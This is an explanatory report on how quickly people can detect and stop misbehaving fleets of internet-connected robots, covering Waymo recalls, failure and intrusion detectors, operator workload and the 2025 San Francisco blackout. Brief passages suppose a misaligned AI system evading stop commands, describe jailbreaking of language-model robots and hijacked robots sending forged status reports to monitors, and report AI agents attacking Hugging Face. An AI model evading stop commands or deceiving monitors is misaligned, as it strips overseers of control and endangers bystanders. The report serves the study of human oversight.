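# Intervention time and human oversight for networks of internet-connected autonomous robots

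## What intervention time means for a robot fleet

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each movement. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse carriers, delivery drones and humanoid factory workers. Companies often run these robots in fleets, which are groups that share software, an operator or a cloud service. Intervention time is the limited time people have, after a fleet starts doing something harmful, to stop it and still prevent the harm. Human oversight works only if people can stop the machines within that time.

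Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, counted eight cases of its cars entering freeway lanes closed for construction. On 6 November it narrowed the conditions under which the cars could drive, but three more drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. They hit nobody. According to the recall filing summarised in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the driving system could continue at high speed inside a closed lane, so something or somebody had to stop each car before it reached workers or equipment. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and by the 11th its interim fix covered the whole fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that California barred the cars from its freeways and that Waymo then halted freeway trips across the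 United States.

When one car is heading for a road crew, people have seconds to act. The flaw that caused this was in every Waymo car, and the company took 41 days from the first recorded entry to apply an interim fix across the fleet.

### The sum and the margin

The time people need in order to stop a fleet is the response time, and it has four parts:

response time = detection + decision + delivery + stopping

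Detection lasts from the start of the harmful action until somebody recognises it as harmful. Decision covers working out what is happening and choosing what to halt, which may be one car, every car in a city or the whole fleet. Delivery is the transmission of the command from the operator's console through the network to the robot's own computer. Stopping is the physical stage, which ends when the robot reaches a safe state, meaning that it endangers nobody. The margin is the intervention time minus the response time, and if it is zero or negative, the human response comes too late.

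In a hypothetical example, a car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in a closed lane, with workers 300 metres ahead. It brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 5 seconds and 50 metres to stop. It must therefore start braking within the first 250 metres, which take 12.5 seconds. Adding the 5 seconds of braking gives an intervention time of 17.5 seconds. If an operator takes 6 seconds to notice the problem and 4 to decide, and the command takes 1 second to arrive, the response time including braking is 16 seconds, which leaves a margin of 1.5 seconds.

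If the operator notices two seconds later, the margin drops to minus half a second. The car begins to brake with 40 metres left and reaches the workers at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h). A negative margin means that intervention comes too late to prevent the harm, but it is still worthwhile, because braking takes off more than half the car's speed. The operator cannot change the 17.5 seconds, which depend on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance.

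In a fleet, the response time has to be short enough for each machine separately. If a stop command reaches nearly all the cars immediately but reaches a few of them an hour later, the response time for those few is over an hour.

### Two related measures

"Intervention time" does not appear to have a single agreed definition. Related fields measure similar things under different names and start or stop the clock at different points. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) gives the most exact version. It describes a design in which several independent driving programs inside one car check each other's plans. It uses the term "last safe intervention time" and likens this to "plan b" and "time to response" in earlier work.

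The car's software computes it afresh about ten times a second. It takes the path that a driving program plans to follow and estimates the risk at each small step ahead, multiplying the probability of every bad event, such as a collision, by its severity and adding up the results. It finds the first step at which the risk crosses a set threshold. Then it tries each earlier step as the moment to abandon the plan and brake as hard as the car allows, and works out the risk again for the combined path. In symbols, with θ as the moment of switching:

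last safe intervention time = the largest θ for which "follow the plan until θ, then brake" keeps the risk below the threshold at every step

The combined path has to pass this test against every program's picture of the surroundings, because one program may have missed a pedestrian that another has seen. If the plan contains no unreasonable risk, the value is infinite. If no moment of switching removes the risk, the value is zero. (It is also zero when only braking at this very instant would do.)

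This measure differs from the one in the calculation above. It counts the time until braking must begin rather than until the car has stopped, so the hypothetical car would have 12.5 seconds instead of 17.5. It also covers only a short period. In the simulations of Hanselaar and colleagues, the programs predicted three seconds of motion, so they would not yet have taken workers 300 metres away into account. The simulated car counted as sufficiently safe with 1.9 seconds left and began emergency braking at 0.4 seconds. Thresholds like these suit software that decides by itself, but they leave very little time for a person in an office to notice the problem, think and press a button.

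The measure also covers only one vehicle. For many machines with the same flaw, the better starting point is Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the think tank Center for a New American Security. Scharre defines an autonomous system's damage potential as the damage it can do when it fails, before a person can correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task and its surroundings are, and on the time from failure to corrective action. For a weapon, it also depends on how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

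The form of human control determines how long a failure can continue. If a machine waits for approval after each task, its operator can halt it before the next one. If it carries on unless somebody intervenes, it can do harm for as long as it takes the message to travel and the operator to understand what is wrong. With no contact, a failing weapon could in the extreme case keep firing until its magazine is empty. Scharre is sceptical of largely nominal supervision. Handing the wheel to an inattentive passenger at highway speed in dense traffic is, in his words, "merely the illusion of control". People may notice a failure only after it has happened, so he does not claim that they prevent failures, but they can limit the damage if they have enough time.

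Scharre then extends the argument from one system to all of its copies. Identical machines share their software flaws, so a military has to add up the potential damage from every weapon of that type in operation. His example of a shared flaw is a flight of eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line together on their first Pacific deployment. Thousands of Waymo cars shared the closed-lane flaw, but only eleven incidents surfaced in 40 days because few cars met the arrangement of cones that triggered it. Scharre's total is therefore best read as an upper limit, which a fleet approaches when the trigger reaches many machines at the same moment.

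### How a connected fleet is built

*Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) describes the set-up at Agility Robotics, whose humanoid robots work in warehouses and factories. Each robot carries a computer that runs its perception, control and skills. A cloud service named Arc assigns tasks and workflows, and staff use it through a web-based operator console. A separate platform manages the devices, which include chargers and safety systems as well as robots. It checks their identity and sends them software updates, AI models, settings, calibrations and passwords over the network.

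The connection between robot and cloud is the weak part. Bogle and Corpuz describe robots that drop off unreliable Wi-Fi, store data locally and reconcile it with the cloud afterwards. Engineers must therefore write commands that have the same effect whether they arrive once or twice. Bogle and Corpuz also recommend that the system mark a robot's state as unknown when it can't determine it. Detecting a problem and delivering an intervention usually depend on this same link, so when it fails, the operator can no longer see the robot or halt it. Agility's engineers prioritize fast recovery over preventing failures, and they track the average time to detect a fault and the average time to repair it. These measures are close to response time, but their purpose is to keep robots available, and a robot can be fully available while it does harm.

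People can also help from a distance in two ways. In remote assistance, a person answers the robot's questions or suggests an action, and the robot keeps control of its movements. In teleoperation, the person controls the movements directly, which requires a good connection throughout.

An over-the-air update can repair every robot in a fleet without a workshop visit, but it is a slow way to intervene. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, rolled forward and hit another vehicle. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo began sending out the fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 182 days after the crash. Part of that time presumably went into finding and testing the right behaviour, and rushing an update to thousands of cars can also be dangerous.

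How fast a function has to run determines whether it survives a lost connection. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, gives figures for two control systems. In GR00T N1, the part that interprets images and language runs 10 times a second, and the part that produces movements runs 120 times a second. Helix combines slow reasoning with a movement policy that runs 200 times a second and joint control that runs about 1,000 times a second. A humanoid that had to wait for a distant server to correct its balance would fall over. Balance and the robot's estimate of its own position and motion therefore have to stay on board, while planning, learning and software updates can tolerate network delays.

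A robot can keep moving after its connection is cut, but it can no longer receive new tasks, remote help or a remote stop command. It halts only if its designers built it to do so, for instance when it stops receiving a regular signal called a heartbeat.

### How large the fleets are

Robotaxi fleets have the most reliable counts, because American recalls state how many vehicles they cover. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and planned to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to the German investor page *Pony AI Aktie* (2026). Together, these two fleets exceed the roughly 7,000 commercial robotaxis that Goldman Sachs counted worldwide for 2025.

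Planned fleets are much larger. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. In April 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast about 1 million robotaxis in 2030 and 6 million in 2035, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). That forecast deserves some caution because it has the fleet growing more than a hundredfold in five years and comes from a bank that may have a financial interest in the market.

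Nguyen and colleagues cite Tesla's target of capacity to produce up to 10 million Optimus humanoid robots, but that target doesn't show how many are at work. They expect hundreds of humanoids at a single factory and much larger populations under one service provider, spread over homes and workplaces. These are also expectations, so they don't provide a dated count of warehouse or home robots to compare with the robotaxi count.

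### Malfunction, hijacking and harmful goals

A fleet can become harmful through a malfunction, a hijacking by people, or an AI system that pursues a harmful goal. Each of these causes lengthens different parts of the response time.

A robot can malfunction without any part breaking. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of test drives in which the automated system had to hand back control. Faults accounted for 14% of the cases, and 69% came from a "functional insufficiency", a limitation that makes the system behave dangerously in particular circumstances although nothing has failed. The closed-lane entries look like functional insufficiencies. These affect detection most, because a car that has misread the road will still pass a heartbeat check. More testing helps, but according to Scharre even rigorously tested code has 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines. At the lower rate, the 20 million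 lines of code in an F-35 fighter would still contain about 2,000 errors. A malfunctioning robot doesn't resist being stopped, so a stop command that reaches it will work unless the fault has also affected the stopping mechanism.

Hijackers can interfere with the command to stop a robot. Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers showed they could take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. Newer robots can also be hijacked without breaking into their electronics. Perlo, Robey and colleagues report in *Embodied AI* (2025) that commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants built on language models inherit those models' weakness to jailbreaking, the use of crafted instructions to get around safety rules. An attacker can choose a moment when few people are watching, feed the console false readings and block the command to halt. This increases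 both the time needed to detect the problem and the time needed to deliver the command, by amounts the attacker controls.

Perlo and colleagues class misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions, as accidental harm, alongside hardware malfunctions. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of risks, since no person meant the harm, but the two can differ in intervention time. A system pursuing a harmful goal may work around attempts to stop it, much as a hijacker would, but with no person for the police to find. The swarm in their hypothetical example, which runs people over while trying to free itself from a jam, might still obey a stop command. If a system had learned to evade stop commands, the delivery term in the sum would have no upper limit.

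## Noticing that a fleet is misbehaving

The response time begins with detection. A company may learn of trouble from the robots, fleet-monitoring software, remote operators, people on the street or outside security researchers. Any of these sources can miss a problem, and a hijacked robot may look normal to most of them.

### How people find out

A robot's own fault report is usually the quickest sign of trouble. The onboard computer can detect a dead sensor or an overheated motor almost immediately and send a code to the operator's console. But it reports only the faults its designers anticipated, so a car that misreads a closed lane may send no code.

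A fault can also disable the computer that should report it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a one-day run in which 96 robots practised packing phones. Four of them stopped within two minutes of each other because host memory ran out, and they didn't resume. In a case like this, the console may show only that the robots have stopped reporting, which bad Wi-Fi could also cause.

Fleet monitoring software compares readings from all the robots, so it can find patterns that no single robot's readings would show. Which problems it finds depends on which measurements it tracks. The 96 robots had 30 fault incidents across 22 machines, yet their total output hardly changed. In the 14 incidents that allowed a before-and-after comparison, the fleet typically completed 99% as many attempts in the ten minutes after the fault as in the ten minutes before, and never less than 88%. Keeping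 output steady through faults is good engineering for a fleet that has to keep working, but a manager who watched only output would have missed nearly every fault.

A remote operator can recognise harm that no rule describes, such as a robot blocking a wheelchair ramp. This matters because a robot can behave dangerously and still complete its task. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that an early mistake can also cause no harm until a later step, when the robot touches something. An operator has to be looking at the right robot at the right moment to catch either problem. In the phone-packing run, people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. A typical attempt lasted 3.2 minutes, and the label didn't record when in that time a failure began.

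Bystanders and police can see what a robot does, regardless of what its software reports. They quickly notice a robot that is in the way, as they did when Waymo cars stalled during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. But each person usually sees only one robot on one occasion. Someone who saw a Waymo car enter a closed lane would have had no reason to suspect that every car had the same flaw. Bystanders may also not know whom to call, and someone at the company has to connect their reports.

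Security researchers can give the earliest warning because they look for flaws before anyone exploits them. However, they choose their own targets and usually cannot see what a company's robots are doing at a given moment.

### Early detection and false alarms

A more sensitive alarm sounds earlier, but also more often when nothing is wrong. In an example with invented numbers, a fleet of 10,000 robots averages 10 unexplained stops an hour by chance, and the company sets an alarm to sound at 20 stops in an hour. If the stops are independent, chance alone will set off the alarm in about one hour out of 290, or once every 12 days. A bad software update that halts 500 robots together will set it off at once.

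Now suppose that a hijacker makes five robots stop, each in front of a fire exit. The count for that hour rises from about 10 to about 15, and the alarm fails to sound eleven times out of twelve. Lowering the threshold to 15 would catch the five stops slightly more than half the time, but it would also cause about two false alarms a day. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong will probably take longer to act on the next alarm, so a lower threshold can delay the decision to act even when it speeds up detection.

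The company could count over a longer period instead. If the hijacker stopped five robots every hour, the daily total would rise from about 240 to about 360. That total typically varies by only about 15 by chance, so the attack would be obvious, but the company would learn of it up to a day late. It would do better to record where each robot stopped, because five robots stopped in front of fire exits are suspicious even when the hourly total is an unremarkable fifteen.

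Ten stops an hour may also be too low an estimate. The phone-packing robots had 30 incidents in 660 robot-hours, and 10,000 robots with the same fault rate would have about 450 incidents an hour. Commercial robots presumably break down less often than robots in a training experiment, but even a tenth of that rate would mean about 45 incidents an hour, more than four times the example's figure.

Normal work also varies widely. According to *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026), standard methods for detecting a change in a signal give too many false alarms on industrial robots, because the signal changes whenever the robot switches from one movement to another. Methods that look for rare readings can also give false alarms when a task is infrequent but normal. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a drone flight dataset, notes that an anomaly can be an early sign of failure but doesn't always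 lead to one.

Someone also has to decide in advance which alarm justifies halting the fleet. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no shared criteria for detecting when general-purpose AI systems escape human oversight, and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They did not study robots, but a robot company without a threshold would have to decide on one while the harm continued.

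### What published detectors achieve

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small detector that reads the internal state of such a model. At each step, the detector scores how likely the task is to fail, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold changes over the course of the task. The designers set it with a statistical method called conformal prediction, recording the scores from successful runs and choosing a threshold that few of those runs would have crossed.

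In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) studied the timing of failure alarms. The SAFE detector learns from whole runs labelled as successes or failures, so its training treats the first seconds of a failed run as failure even when the robot was still doing everything right. Ma and colleagues show that SAFE raised the alarm too early in one run and too late in another. They went through simulated runs frame by frame, marked when each robot first went wrong, and trained a new detector with a small share of these labels.

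On tasks that were not in its training data, the detector's performance depended on the robot's AI model. With one model, it scored a randomly chosen failing moment higher than a randomly chosen normal moment 90.5% of the time. With another, OpenVLA, the same version of the detector did so only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that changes its robots' AI model therefore can't assume that its failure detector will still work.

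At its most accurate setting, the new detector raised the alarm slightly before the average moment of failure. Ma and colleagues count this as an advantage because it leaves time to intervene. But an operator who responds to an early alarm may see a robot that is still behaving normally and dismiss the alarm. Ma and colleagues also measured timing as a share of each run, so their results don't give a delay in seconds to include in the response-time sum.

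A threshold calibrated in one warehouse may not suit another. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust to changed surroundings by training and calibrating them on deliberately altered scenes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that combines two detectors. One looks for erratic movements, and the other uses an AI model to judge from images whether the robot is making progress. Together they cover more kinds of failure, but either can raise an alarm, so in the worst case their false alarms add together. Sentinel also recognises failures only as they happen and doesn't predict them.

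Break-in detectors have scored well in published research. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys security research on remotely controlled four-legged robots. One detector for ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, was right 97.1% of the time and raised a false alarm on 1.8% of harmless traffic. Other detectors in the survey had false-alarm rates from under 1% to 2.3%. A narrower check, which looks for tampering with a robot's camera-based position tracking, took less than 100 milliseconds and was 99.5% accurate. Software can therefore detect some attacks long before a person could look at a screen.

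A false-alarm rate of 1.8% is still high for a large fleet. If the detector judged each of 10,000 robots once an hour, it would raise about 180 false alarms an hour. Even if it also caught all five of the hijacked robots in the earlier example, they would make up fewer than 3% of the alarms. (This calculation is illustrative, since the published rate comes from recorded network traffic.)

Sabouri regards the published scores as upper bounds. Nobody has built an intrusion dataset for four-legged robots, whose network traffic changes with their gait and the terrain, so nobody knows how well the detectors would work on them. *Securing Swarms* (2025) also finds little work on intrusion detection for ROS 2 and attributes this partly to a shortage of data.

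Robots can also check each other. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026), five honest robots agreed on a direction of travel while three hostile robots pretended to be nine. Each honest robot examined its neighbours' radio signals for signs that several supposed robots shared one transmitter. A single observation was weak evidence, so the robot ignored a neighbour's messages until it had enough observations to trust that neighbour.

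Sorting every neighbour correctly took an average of about 40 observations per link, and in 35 trials the honest robots accepted no hostile messages. An older method needed only about 24 observations, but it let robots trust their neighbours from the start. They accepted about 70 hostile messages per trial before shutting out the attackers, and in every trial the group ended up with a heading outside the range of the honest robots' original headings.

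The new method still takes time to detect an attacker, but the delay holds back the honest robots, which cannot cooperate fully at first. Cutting the permitted risk of ever trusting a hostile link from 5% to 1% raised the average number of observations needed to 51. The method also worked well with larger groups, needing about 91 observations in simulations with 500 honest and 500 hostile robots. Its main limitation is that it relies on radio signals, which can expose one transmitter posing as several, but a hijacked robot that keeps its own identity would have to be detected another way.

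### Hijacked robots that look normal

An attacker who gains control of a robot can wait before using it. During that wait, the robot does its usual work, so a monitor that compares its behaviour with normal behaviour finds no difference. A year without alarms is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is secure.

The security advisory *CVE-2026-7413* describes an undocumented remote-access service in Yarbo robots. An intruder who used it could install components that survived restarts and software updates. Combined with two related flaws, the service could expose the whole fleet. People can find a hidden service like this by inspecting the software, but not by watching how the robots behave. A company that monitors only behaviour therefore cannot begin to detect the intrusion before the first harmful act.

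Once a hijacked robot acts, it may send false reports. Encryption and digital signatures protect a message on its way to the operator, but *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) explains that they don't establish that the message matches the robot's physical state. While driving down a corridor, a hijacked delivery robot could keep up its heartbeat signal and send a correctly signed message that it is charging at its dock.

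To notice the lie, the company needs information from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a ceiling camera, a door sensor or a person in the corridor. Software can then check whether the robot is moving as it should. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) builds on an earlier method that learned how robots normally move when they spread out over an area. The earlier method correctly identified more than 90% of faulty or hostile robots and more than 90% of normal ones. This is useful in a small group, but in a fleet of 10,000, wrongly flagging even 5% of normal robots would produce about 500 false suspects.

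Owners can also be slow to recognise that their own systems are responsible for an attack. AI software agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July.

### When outsiders find the way in

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a video game controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The login details for his own vacuum also gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their cameras, microphones and maps. DroneXL (2026) explains that the server checked whether a user had a valid login but didn't restrict which robots' messages that user could read. Azdoufal's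 program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes.

Monitoring user accounts might have revealed that one customer was receiving data from thousands of homes, but checking the vacuums for faults would have found nothing because none had malfunctioned.

It is disputed who found the flaw first, but an outsider showed that DJI's first fix was incomplete. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* dates the discovery to an internal review in late January, before two outside researchers reported the same problem. DJI released a first fix on 8 February and a second on 10 February, and found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. According to DroneXL, which draws on reporting by The Verge, a DJI spokesperson said the company had fixed the flaw, and shortly afterwards Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still reachable. The first fix had not reached all the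 servers.

A clearer case is Pudu Robotics, a Chinese maker of service robots for restaurants and hospitals. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) describes a similar gap in Pudu's servers, which accepted any valid login without checking whether the user owned the robot. An intruder could have sent other people's robots to new destinations or cancelled their tasks. The researcher wrote to Pudu's sales, support and technical teams on 12 August 2025 and to more than 50 employees on 21 August. After getting no answer, the researcher warned large customers, including a Japanese company with over 7,000 restaurants. Pudu replied within 48 hours and closed the gap two days later.

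BobDaHacker at first accused Pudu of ignoring the warnings, but withdrew the accusation on 3 September after meeting with the company. Pudu had not received the first emails, and it had started work on a repair as soon as it saw the report through another channel. For more than a week, BobDaHacker knew that a stranger could command the robots but could not stop them or reach anyone who could. Pudu has since set up an email address for security reports. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that in September 2025 outside researchers also disclosed the flaws in Unitree's walking robots.

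## How many robots one person can supervise

Once somebody notices a problem, the time until a decision depends partly on how many other robots need the same person. If a remote operator takes 30 seconds to help each stuck car, a car with 60 others ahead of it in the queue will wait half an hour.

### From a request to an action

*The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* describes how a driver takes over from an automated car. The driver searches the surroundings for information, forms a plan, chooses the best option and carries it out. A remote operator must connect to the vehicle before doing the same.

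*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the steps of remote driving. The car drives itself and keeps sending data while the operator waits. When a notification arrives, the operator connects, assesses the situation and sends driving commands, which the car checks as it carries them out. After passing the obstacle, the operator brings the car to a safe state, hands control back and watches until the two disconnect. The operator is busy from the notification until the disconnection, so one robot occupies a person for longer than the manoeuvre takes.

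Understanding the scene is hard even with a single vehicle. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 volunteers at Cranfield University watched several screens for hazards. Around a ground vehicle, they monitored four camera views and eight other vehicles. Around a drone, they monitored four views and 14 other drones at three heights. They wore a vest that vibrated to indicate where a hazard was, and they only had to report hazards, not steer. At four views per machine, an operator responsible for ten drones would have 40 views to watch.

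### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers sitting in the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request until the person starts driving manually. It also reports that researchers use the terms inconsistently, so figures from different experiments may not measure quite the same thing.

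In a 2022 simulator experiment, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people took an average of 3.12 seconds to react (standard deviation 0.62 seconds). Their reaction time did not vary significantly with visibility, the distance to the car in front or how that car changed speed, so they did not react noticeably faster when the situation was more urgent.

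*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) cites a similar average reaction time of 2.72 seconds, then compares it with the warning that two cars gave in road tests. In the scenarios where the cars drifted out of their lane, one car issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver with average reactions who relied on the request would begin to act more than two seconds after the car left the lane.

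*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. It also cites a study in which drivers understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. A person can act within three seconds, but may not yet understand the situation.

Real operators would probably take even longer than these times, because the people in such experiments know that a request is coming. In both *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each participant went through nine takeovers. The request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, and seven seconds before a collision. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 people got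 4, 8 or 12 seconds of warning and could watch a countdown. Participants had other tasks to distract them, but being distracted for a minute is very different from waiting for hours, as a real operator might.

Driverless-vehicle companies publish the network delay for their remote staff but very little about how quickly those staff respond. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote assistance. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. It described the average time from a car's request to the delivery of advice only as "a matter of seconds". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, lists average one-way delays ranging from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds for May Mobility.

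The senator's office considers these delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This concern applies to Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. It applies less when staff only advise the car, because the car keeps control of its movements while it waits. The human part of the delay is also much longer. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 5 metres in 250 milliseconds and 62 metres in the 3.12 seconds that drivers took to react.

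In the earlier closed-lane example, the margin was 1.5 seconds, so taking three seconds longer to decide would have made the command 1.5 seconds late.

### Staying alert through a shift

People find it harder to pay attention when nothing happens for long periods, which is common with a well-functioning fleet. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) assumes that people tire and cannot effectively watch several robots at once. It therefore proposes that robots request help when they need it, so that nobody has to watch them continuously.

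Waymo's remote assistants wait in a shared pool, respond to a request from one car and then return to the pool. They do not monitor cars for signs of trouble. This makes good use of their attention, but they help only when a car's software detects uncertainty.

Answering questions is also tiring, and shifts are long. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told the senator that remote specialists for Aurora's driverless trucks work 12-hour shifts and must leave their workstations during breaks. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours a shift in their seats, and the company uses software to detect inattention. Waymo's shifts last about nine hours, and its assistants can log out when they are tired.

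These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how quickly an operator responds near the end of a shift. Waymo tracks how long each assistant takes to handle a request and whether the answer is correct. That data could help answer the question, but Waymo's reply to the senator includes no results from the tracking.

### Robots per person

A simple formula gives the number of robots that one person can keep working, known as the fan-out. It uses the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without help, and the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to help it:

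robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose, for illustration, that each robot works for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help. While one robot works, a person can help 30 others for one minute each, then return to the first just as it needs help again. One person can therefore supervise 31 robots.

The interaction time has to include everything the operator does for a robot. If the operator needs an extra 30 seconds to understand each new scene, the interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 21.

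If a disturbance such as heavy snow cuts the neglect time from 30 minutes to 2, and each robot still needs one minute of help, the same person can handle only three robots. A person who remains responsible for all 31 needs 31 minutes to help each one once. In each round, a robot works for 2 minutes instead of 30, gets help for 1 and waits for 28, even though the operator is working as fast as before.

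The formula also overestimates how many robots one person can supervise on an ordinary day, because it assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. In practice they sometimes do, and one has to wait. The wait only delays a robot that has paused somewhere harmless, but it does harm if the robot is blocking a fire station, and the formula doesn't account for that harm.

In February 2026, Waymo reported having about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. If it still had 70 on duty when the fleet reached 4,488 cars in November, each would have had about 64. Waymo keeps its actual ratio confidential. A higher ratio may be reasonable, since Waymo reports that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to. But a car that rarely needs help in normal conditions can still need it often during a disturbance.

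A fleet can also decide which robot gets help first. In the system that Robohub describes, each robot calculates its own priority score, and people help those with the highest scores. Its developers tested it in simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, and in a physical experiment with four robot arms and two people. The simulated supervisors were algorithms, which don't get tired or need time to understand a new scene. In an emergency, a robot that has misread its surroundings may give itself a low score.

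### When many robots ask at once

A company can staff for a high average demand if its robots ask for help independently. Suppose that a fleet has 3,000 cars and that each asks for help about once every 30 minutes, which makes 100 requests a minute. If 70 operators take 30 seconds each, they can answer 140 requests a minute. By chance, the requests will exceed 140 in only about one minute out of 16,000, or once every 11 days, and the operators will soon catch up. (These inputs are illustrative, because Waymo publishes neither the request rate nor the handling time.)

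The calculation no longer holds when one event makes many cars request help at once. If 1,000 cars send requests at the same moment and no others arrive, 70 operators need about 7 minutes to answer them all. If the usual 100 requests a minute keep coming, the operators can answer only 40 more a minute, so clearing the backlog takes 25 minutes. If the event pushes new requests above 140 a minute, the queue grows for as long as the event lasts.

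Hiring for the peak is expensive because most of the operators would normally have nothing to do. To answer 1,000 simultaneous requests within one minute, the company would need 500 operators on duty. Some operators may also be unqualified to handle a given request. Waymo sends each request only to an assistant with the right certification, and it reserves the most complex tasks for a specialist team in the United States, so if 70 people are on duty, fewer than 70 may be able to answer a particular question.

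Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its reply to the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are. If they are overloaded, it can call in more people, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to customers. Taking cars out of service reduces future requests for help, but it works only if the company acts before the queue becomes long, because the cars already on the road still need help and some may need it to leave the road.

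### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Many Waymo cars stopped during the blackout. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars can do this without help, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. A car typically continues once it has received advice, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

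Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the blackout. It attributed the trouble to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed responses. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told city supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout. By evening, he said, more of them were requesting help, and some waited at intersections for an answer.

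Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., so each car stopped about twice on average. Some accounts misreport the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

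The stoppages averaged fewer than three a minute over those 11 hours, far below the 140 requests a minute that the 70 operators in the illustrative example could handle. Either the requests came in sharp bursts, or they far outnumbered the recorded stoppages, or each answer took much longer than 30 seconds. Outsiders can't tell which explanation matters most, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

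Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. One unanswered request could therefore hold up several cars.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

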